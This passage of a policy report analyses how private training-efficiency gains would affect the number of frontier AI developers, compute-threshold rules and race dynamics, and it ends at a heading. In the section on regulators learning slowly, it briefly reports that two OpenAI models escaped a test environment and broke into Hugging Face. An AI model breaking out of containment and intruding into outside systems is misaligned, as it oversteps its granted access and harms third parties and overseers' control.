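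More generally, if effective compute grows as C^(1+s), where C is raw compute, a tenfold limit on the gap in effective compute corresponds to a limit of 10^(1/(1+s)) on the gap in raw compute. For the Transformer, s was about 0.4, which gives a limit of roughly fivefold. A developer with a fifth of the leader's raw compute would then be at the edge of the frontier, even if it knew every method the leader used.

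The growing gain also matters when a developer keeps its discovery private. If one of the three largest developers found this method, it would end up alone at the frontier, while one of the thirty would only just reach the frontier. Large developers would therefore benefit more from such methods, even if small developers were equally likely to find them.

### How many developers are near the frontier now

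In July 2026, six developers had a model that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with two in early June. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the best scores were:

| Developer | Best score, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 |
| OpenAI | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | 57 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 54 |
| Z.ai | 51 |
| Meta | 51 |

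For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two companies had held the frontier on this index. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed models from Meta, SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and Google with scores between 59 and 61. Some of these weren't their developers' best models, so the leaders may have been further ahead than they appear on the list. Seven developers appear on at least one of the two lists.

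A developer close to the frontier may not stay there. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 on the September list. Artificial Analysis now gives it 37 on its *Muse Spark 1.3* page, where the median for comparable models is 44. Most of that drop must come from a change in the index, because the model didn't get worse. But rivals have also released newer models, and Meta has replaced Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder.

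User votes show developers closer together. In March 2026, months before the July launches, four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts Anthropic first with 1,503 points. xAI was 8 points behind, Google 9, OpenAI 22, Alibaba 54 and DeepSeek 79. These ratings work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 79-point lead over DeepSeek means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. But voters may not notice differences that matter a great deal in long programming tasks.

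The number of frontier developers also depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index of ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The top score on that index has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, though the average lag measured directly was four months. A one-year limit could include several Chinese developers, while a three-month limit would usually exclude them.

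Recent leads have been short. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, but Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. So a private gain worth a year of progress would be a big change from recent experience, even if it was small compared with jumps in other technologies.

### How the leading developers' computing power compares

If one developer found a better method, how many developers remained near the frontier would depend on their compute, which test scores don't measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025. It converts their chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed.

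The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation. It shows how many of these five developers would have at least a tenth of the highest effective compute if only the developer in that row had a tenfold gain in training efficiency. It assumes that each developer uses the same share of its chips for its largest training run.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Still at the frontier |
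|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 5 |

Without a private gain, all five easily qualify, since OpenAI has less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If OpenAI alone had a tenfold gain, only it would qualify, though Google DeepMind would miss the bar by so little that it might qualify given the uncertainty in the estimates. If SpaceXAI alone had the gain, all five would still qualify. A private gain of less than about 3.5-fold wouldn't exclude any of the five, whichever had it.

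These estimates leave out Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the first version covers only the largest American developers because its researchers know that part of the industry better. Moonshot and Z.ai have models near the frontier, so a complete count by test scores would include them, though a count by compute might not.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates were running worldwide. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use from cloud companies and own very little of it.

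A newcomer with a good method could therefore rent chips too. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 320,000 H100s for three months. That is over half of SpaceXAI's total at the end of 2025. With a tenfold efficiency gain, the run would need only 32,000. Many more companies could afford to rent 32,000 chips than 320,000, as long as they had to pay only for the final training run.

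### What else a newcomer needs

The final training run is usually a small part of the cost of developing a model. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. The roughly $4 million cost of Magic's largest run excludes the failed attempts and smaller tests that came before it.

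Suppose a developer uses 50% of its compute to serve users, 40% for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A tenfold gain that affects only the final runs would free 9% of its compute. If the gain also cut the compute needed for experiments tenfold, it would free 45%. The second case may be more realistic for a general improvement in training, because most experiments are small training runs. But some experiments test whether a method works at a particular scale, and a developer can't simply run those with a tenth of the compute.

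Good training text can be as hard to get as chips. Pilz and colleagues warned that developers might use up high-quality text by 2026, and that a company with exclusive data could gain an advantage that rivals couldn't overcome with compute alone. Better algorithms can help because they often learn more from the same text. But if the efficiency gain comes from a private dataset, publishing the algorithm would do little to help others catch up.

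Staff are another constraint. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a developer with enough compute needs skilled people to use it well. Large training runs spread the work over many thousands of chips, and delays in moving data between them can leave much of the hardware idle. An efficiency gain makes the job easier if it lets a newcomer train on fewer chips, but not if the frontier has advanced and reaching it takes as many chips as before.

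Developers also need compute to serve users, and OpenAI has around a billion of them. A developer with an excellent model but few chips could earn little from it directly, which would make it harder to pay for the next one. It could license the model, release it for other companies to run, or rent more capacity. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, by contrast, rents out some of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google.

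Low revenue hasn't kept Chinese developers away from the frontier so far. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, yet Moonshot and Z.ai were among the six developers above 50 in July. They may be relying on investors' money, efficient methods, distillation or a mix of these. The same overview gives more reason to doubt that they can keep up if the leaders keep spending more each year.

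### The case that small models eventually catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that exponential growth in spending will eventually give a developer hardly any advantage over "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending by a factor of about 3.6 every year. For both, chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by a factor of 2.8.

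Prediction error falls towards a minimum as effective compute C rises:

error = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The minimum of 1.7 is the same for both developers, so the difference between their errors after t years is

gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the 10²⁰ FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start, 3.9 is the combined yearly improvement in chips and methods, and 14 also includes the growth in spending. The gap starts at zero and reaches a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, although the larger developer is then spending about 340,000 times as much.

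In this model, a private gain matters most near the peak. If the larger developer also had a permanent tenfold gain, the gap would be 0.065 wider after 3.3 years but only 0.004 wider after ten. Because the smaller developer would keep progressing, even a permanent secret would eventually make almost no difference by this measure.

The evidence for this convergence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved much closer to the best models overall. But when Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or grow. The gap was also largest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the peak around 2027 that their model predicted.

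Cheap models have continued to improve quickly. In August 2026, Willison highlighted an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index for about three cents a task. Models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. Lower prices make good models available to more users, but they don't show that more developers could train them, since DeepSeek was already near the frontier.

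Whether small developers catch up depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the argument about meek models, proves that the gap must eventually disappear on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. The proof assumes that performance never falls as compute rises and that the smaller developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a maximum, the gap usually persists. It can disappear only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by only about 2% when compute goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

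Suppose two models perform long tasks made up of independent steps, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The number of steps n that a model can complete with probability q is

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e)

where e is the chance of an error at each step. With a 1% error rate, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. With a 0.1% error rate, it has the same chance of completing 693. The models' accuracy on each step differs by less than one percentage point, but one can do tasks ten times longer than the other.

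If the error rate falls with compute as prediction error does in the earlier equation, then after ten years the larger developer's model could handle tasks about seven times as long as those the $1,000 model could handle. This gap would keep growing even as the difference in prediction error shrank. A tenfold private gain would multiply the length of the larger developer's tasks by another 1.4, and that advantage would last as long as the gain stayed private. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes.

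Both kinds of measure can be useful. A company that wants software to sort its email may soon be unable to tell a cheap model from the best one, but one that wants months of unsupervised programming may always prefer the developer with more compute. Both measures apply in chess, where a phone can now beat any human champion but stronger programs still beat weaker ones.

Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secret methods could slow smaller developers down. Their result still holds if the smaller developers keep improving at some steady rate, however slow. But convergence could then take a very long time, and frontier models may pull further ahead first. The theorem is about the distant future, so it gives little reassurance about the year or two after a private jump.

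The original argument also assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn by reinforcement or from text they generate themselves. Those models can improve beyond the examples people provide, so the minimum error on human text may not limit what they can do. Developers now rely heavily on both kinds of training, which makes the original argument less convincing for current models than for older ones.

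### Cheaper training can increase total spending

An efficiency gain could lead the top developers to spend more. If effective compute becomes ten times cheaper and they buy twenty times as much of it, their total spending doubles. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

AI spending has risen while training has become more efficient. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Several years of efficiency gains therefore haven't reduced the cost of competing at the frontier. These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because much of the compute serves users, and revenue and investment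 have grown too.

In the worked example, suppose everyone shares the original tenfold gain and the three largest developers then quadruple their spending. Their raw compute rises to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP while everyone else's stays the same, so the other five frontier developers fall behind the frontier. The number of frontier developers drops from eight to three, even though nobody has a private method and all 38 developers can now build what only eight could build before.

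Whether the leaders would choose to spend more depends on what the extra ability is worth. Fogelson and colleagues expect the commercial case for larger training runs to be strongest where performance has no ceiling, because the advantage lasts. Where there is a ceiling, outspending rivals gives a company only a temporary lead. If revenue stopped growing fast enough to pay for larger runs, the gap in compute could also shrink, and more developers would have at least a tenth of the leader's compute.

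## What a jump would do to oversight based on computing power

Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A large efficiency gain would let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, so the model could fall below the threshold. If the gain is public, regulators can lower the threshold, although they have been slow to change it so far. If the developer keeps the gain secret, regulators may not know that they need to lower it.

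### Why regulators count operations

Training compute is a convenient measure for lawmakers. Developers set their compute budgets before training starts, auditors can check the total afterwards, and the total is broadly comparable across companies, as Epoch AI points out in an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind. Tests of ability, by contrast, can't be run until a model exists. Compute was also a good guide to ability when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then took 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model.

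Training compute is now a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-4o scored 48%, although Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training behind o1 added less than 10% to the compute. Laws also differ in what they count. The EU's total includes the compute used to generate training text with other models, but a 2023 US executive order left it out. For Microsoft's phi-4, that compute came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. When a company distills a small model from a large one, regulators usually count only the small model's training. Models can also do more when they have tools or more time to think, though MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that longer thinking doesn't completely undermine training compute thresholds.

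Epoch AI still thinks compute can help regulators choose which models to examine, even if it isn't a precise measure of each model's capability. A rough filter is enough if the most capable models are nearly always among those that used the most compute. But if a developer kept a large efficiency gain private, its models could be among the most capable without using the most compute.

### The thresholds in force

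The EU and California have the main compute thresholds now in force. State of AI's *Global AI Regulation Corpus* (2026) gives the EU's figures, and AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies* gives California's.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with heavier duties |
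| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | History: revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ FLOP | History: dropped in May 2025 |

Under SB 53, large developers above the threshold must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

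The EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk on the basis of its abilities, even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that used little compute can still face the heavier duties, but only if the AI Office notices it.

### How many models the thresholds will catch

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will have passed each threshold by the end of each year. The table gives their median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

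| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it goes into training released models. They then divide that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They tested the method on 2020–2023, and the true counts all fell within its intervals. This is a weak test because they built the method with data from the same years. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also projects rapid growth, from 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

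Kumar and Manning measure models by the operations used to train them, so their forecast doesn't show how capable the models will be. If efficiency improves even threefold a year, a model trained with 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2028 will match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, when they published. The 165 models they forecast above the EU threshold could then be a small fraction of all the models as capable as the first to cross it.

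Regulators may want to raise the computing-power threshold as more models pass it, so that they can concentrate on a manageable number. But they may also want to lower it as training becomes more efficient, because models with the same abilities will then take less computing power to train and could fall below it.

### A strong model below the line

Magic's larger run used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times as much as GPT-3. That is a sixth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a sixtieth of California's. Magic could use another five times that amount on post-training and still stay below the EU threshold. If it offered the model in Europe, the basic duties for general-purpose models would apply, but the heavier duties for systemic-risk models wouldn't apply automatically.

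A threshold based on effective compute would probably cover this model. If the 12-fold to 127-fold gains that Magic reports over DeepSeek's models held for the larger run, the model's effective compute would be between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the sixfold gain that Magic's mathematics results directly support would put it almost exactly at the EU threshold, so whether the model is covered depends on which test the regulator chooses.

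The models that Magic compared itself with are below the line too, at least if one counts only pre-training.

| Model | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Magic's larger model | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

DeepSeek V4 Pro would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with just 3% more compute, so post-training may well have taken it over. Still, leading open models can fall below this threshold even when nobody has a secret method.

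Small developers are the most likely to go unnoticed. A company would need a private efficiency gain of more than a hundredfold to match a 10²⁷ FLOP run while staying below 10²⁵. A leading developer with a tenfold gain would more likely use it to build a better model than to save compute. It would still train with 10²⁷ FLOP, and regulators would still examine the model, but they might not realize that it was as good as a model anyone else would need 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

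### Why a private gain is harder to adjust for

If Magic published its recipe, regulators could test it and lower the threshold to match. Epoch AI notes that periodic updates would be enough if better pre-training algorithms were the only thing changing. A tenfold gain that everyone could use would justify cutting the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, but the lower threshold would also catch weaker models trained with older methods. In Kumar and Manning's data for 2023, 4 models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and 19 exceeded 10²⁴.

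The EU has found it difficult to adjust its threshold even for public efficiency gains. The threshold dates from 2023, and experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria may matter more for a private gain, since they could help the AI Office justify designating a capable model that used little compute.

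If a developer keeps an efficiency gain private, regulators may have nothing to respond to until it releases a model. Regulators can also be slow to learn of much more visible events. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

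### Do limits on compute slow the search for better methods?

A strict enough limit on compute might prevent efficiency jumps by making better methods harder to find. Barnett (2025) tested this idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using 36 pre-training innovations from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips.

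Many of the innovations took very little computing power to develop. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250,000 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine, such as ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, still needed a lot of hardware.

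Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a limit on compute would have ruled out. Capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The published experiments account for only part of the compute needed to develop an innovation, because they exclude failed attempts and much of the later work to check that a method helps large models. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully. Innovations with measurable compute needs required about 2.5 times more compute each year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap near that level would restrict research more often.

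Barnett also gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that just two changes produced most of the gain up to 2023, so a cap that blocked half of the innovations could prevent most of the gain or hardly any of it. The Transformer took little computing power to develop, which suggests that a cap would fail to block at least some of the most valuable methods.

Forethought argues that a cap on compute would work better than such counts suggest, because developers can find a method with little compute without getting its full benefit. It estimates that if developers had kept training at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven.

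Suppose a new method's efficiency gain grows as the Transformer's did, by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. If the gain is 100-fold at 10²⁷ FLOP, it is only about 7-fold at 10²⁴. Barnett's evidence suggests that a company could discover the method under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, but the cap would prevent it from getting most of the benefit.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so the length of the tasks that AI agents can do grows in proportion to compute. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. But compute and task length both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which makes it hard to tell how much task length depends on compute, and the experiments supporting the model are limited.

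Forethought's argument is persuasive about gradual progress but less reassuring about jumps. A cap on training compute stops an efficiency gain from growing with scale, but the gain may already be very large at the cap. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the Transformer was 352 times more efficient than the LSTM at only 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a similar discovery could still cause a very large jump under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

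### A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP

Four MIRI researchers propose rules much stricter than any current law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress towards AI that is far more capable than people. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

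It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They give three reasons why limiting chips isn't enough. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in sudden jumps, like the Transformer, with little warning. And a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

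Forethought's argument weakens the first reason. If compute stayed capped and efficiency doubled every 13 months, efficiency would improve about 600-fold in ten years, compared with 59,000-fold if it tripled every year. Even so, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would then be as good as a 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP run with today's methods, so a fixed cap might not hold for decades. The true rate could be much lower, since the 13-month figure depends mostly on the Transformer.

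The second reason still holds, and Magic's results illustrate it. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Magic's smaller model, which reportedly matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model, took 1.6 × 10²³. Someone who had the recipe could therefore repeat that run on 16 H100s in about nine months, if the model fitted in the chips' memory. The run would be illegal without approval, but the cluster would be small enough to escape monitoring.

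Developing the recipe would be much harder under the agreement. Magic's two previous full-scale runs used 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both would have broken the ban. The ban might have prevented or delayed the discovery, but it would do little to stop a small group from using an existing recipe.

The research limits are meant to close this gap. Inspectors would check that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. They would also interview researchers with the necessary skills, of whom there are perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands. This addresses private gains more directly than any threshold can, but governments would have to watch what scientists work on and decide which ideas are dangerous before anyone has tried them at scale.

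### AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to compute. It recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Regulators would hold back progress in algorithms while training runs kept growing, from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 according to Forethought. The two countries would inspect each other's data centers and jointly raise a shared limit on AI capability.

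Forethought thinks this would make better algorithms harder to suppress. If a method matched current ones at 10²⁶ FLOP and then improved with scale as the Transformer did, it would be about 190 times more efficient than them at 10³² FLOP. Researchers would need little insight to notice an advantage that big.

The extra chips would also be a risk if the deal collapsed. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that Tom Davidson compares them to "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use them for the research that the deal had forbidden. The same post suggests a version of the deal that limits compute instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce.

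*AI 2040* proposes a strong remedy for private efficiency gains, which it calls total research transparency. Companies would have to disclose the designs and training methods used in frontier data centers, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A company couldn't easily stay ahead with a secret method, but the disclosures would also help anyone training models in secret.

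Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the total is the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide, the missing 1.5% would be 240,000, enough to complete a training run of about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, though no single country would be likely to have them all. The planners calculate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A large efficiency jump could shorten that considerably, and if dangerous training became possible on the kind of hardware universities own, neither country could be sure the other was complying.

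*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that large, sudden gains at compute levels far below the frontier have been rare. The record supports this, but if tenfold gains arrive once every eleven years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is still about 60%. Many such gains would work only in very large runs, which inspectors could see, so the chance of one that helps a hidden project is lower by an unknown amount.

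### What regulators could do about a secret gain

Lawmakers could make the threshold fall automatically. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and fell threefold every year would now be at 3.7 × 10²³, and Magic's larger run would be above it. But the rules would then cover many more models, most of them unremarkable. The schedule would also follow the public trend, so a company with a private tenfold gain would be about two years ahead of it. Regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold ten times lower, though the rules would then cover still more models.

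A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would rise as the largest runs grew. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, and a small developer with a very efficient method would be even further below it than it is today.

Testing what models can do avoids the problem of converting compute into ability. It would probably work well for a model already on sale, since anyone can see that it performs far better than its size or price suggests. But testing takes skilled people, and the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, there will be about two models above 10²⁵ FLOP per member of that unit by the end of 2026. Tests also come too late to prevent training, and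 regulators can't test a model they don't know about, such as one a company uses only for its own research.

Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole companies, so that a developer has the same duties whichever model it is working on. This would cover a leading company's internal models and any unusually efficient small ones. The approach could also burden low-risk products, and the law would still need a way to decide which companies to cover. A test based on spending might miss a startup whose largest run cost $4 million.

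The most direct remedy would be to make developers report large efficiency gains. This would take fairly little extra work, because many already measure such gains before changing their training recipes. Magic, for example, tests each change on three models of different sizes. A law could require a confidential report whenever a company's new recipe was, say, five times more efficient than the one it used a year earlier. The rule would have to count the combined effect of all changes, since Magic's gain came from dozens of changes.

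Such a duty would create a file of secrets that rivals and foreign governments would want to steal. It would also depend on honest measurement, which is hard to check when a gain varies so much from test to test. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model smarter, and other companies copying it before American officials understand what has changed.

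Regulators could make reports harder to falsify by checking them against compute records and their own tests. The AI Office can already request technical documents and access to models, so it may be able to spot a developer whose models are consistently more efficient than everyone else's.

Publishing every gain, as *AI 2040* recommends, would remove the need to guard a file of secrets. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that it would also help people learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. But publishing would increase the access effect, because anyone with enough compute could use the new method. It therefore makes more sense when the main worry is one company getting too far ahead than when it is how many people could build a dangerous model.

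Employees may be the only people who can reveal a gain that their company has decided not to report. California's law protects whistleblowers, and the EU has opened a confidential channel for them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar protection in most of the rules it compares, but not in New York's RAISE Act. These protections cost little compared with hiring inspectors, although false or mistaken reports could expose trade secrets. They would be much more useful if companies also had a duty to report gains. Without that duty, keeping an efficient training method secret is ordinary business, and an employee might see nothing to report. Small companies also have few potential whistleblowers. Magic, for example, says it is probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models.

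## How a private gain would affect competition between developers

A developer with a private gain can use its lead to work on safety or to get further ahead. Economists and political scientists study this choice with formal models of races, in which the outcome depends mostly on the size of the lead and what rivals know about it. The models can't estimate how likely a catastrophe is in reality, but they help explain why the same gain could make a race safer or more dangerous.

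### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

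A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team makes its best choice given what the others choose.

The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
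|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams and a larger number of teams both make the race more dangerous here. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is close knows that cutting a few precautions could decide the race.

### What a growing lead is worth

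Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ / e

and the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1.

Suppose, only for illustration, that e is 0.8, the initial lead is 0.2, and each tenfold gain in training efficiency adds 0.2 to capability.

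| Leader's private gain | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 10× | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100× | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1,000× | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

If the smaller developer makes the tenfold gain instead, it catches up with the larger one. Neither developer then takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. With a hundredfold gain, the smaller developer leads by 0.2, and the chance of disaster returns to 75%. So a gain makes this race safer if it goes to the developer already ahead, and more dangerous if it goes to one just behind, unless the gain is large enough to put that developer well ahead.

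### When rivals do not know

Those results assume that rivals can see the gain. If they can't, they keep acting on the old gap. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the model to competing states. They find that when the best performer always wins, the follower's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, or 0.05 in the example before anyone makes a gain.

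The next table applies that result to a secret gain. It assumes that the developer with the gain knows its rival's plans and chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins.

| Who has the gain | Rival unaware | Rival can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, 10× | 55% | 50% |
| Smaller developer, 10× | 75% | 100% |
| Smaller developer, 100× | 55% | 75% |

Secrecy makes little difference when the leader extends its lead. When the smaller developer catches up or overtakes, secrecy makes the race safer, because the old leader keeps taking the precautions it chose when it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the similar case of South Africa, which built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, and whose rivals didn't start a race in response.

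But secrecy also makes it harder for developers to agree to slow down, an effect the one-off race leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Both firms face a growing risk once the better of their AI models gets ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, they may keep to a safe pace because each expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing.

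Unless the risk is high enough that both firms keep to the safe pace anyway, this works only if they can detect cheating quickly. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and internal models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of work at top speed before its rival can react. If a secret method also doubled the cheating firm's top speed, the lead would equal nine months of work at the original top speed.

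### When rivals only suspect

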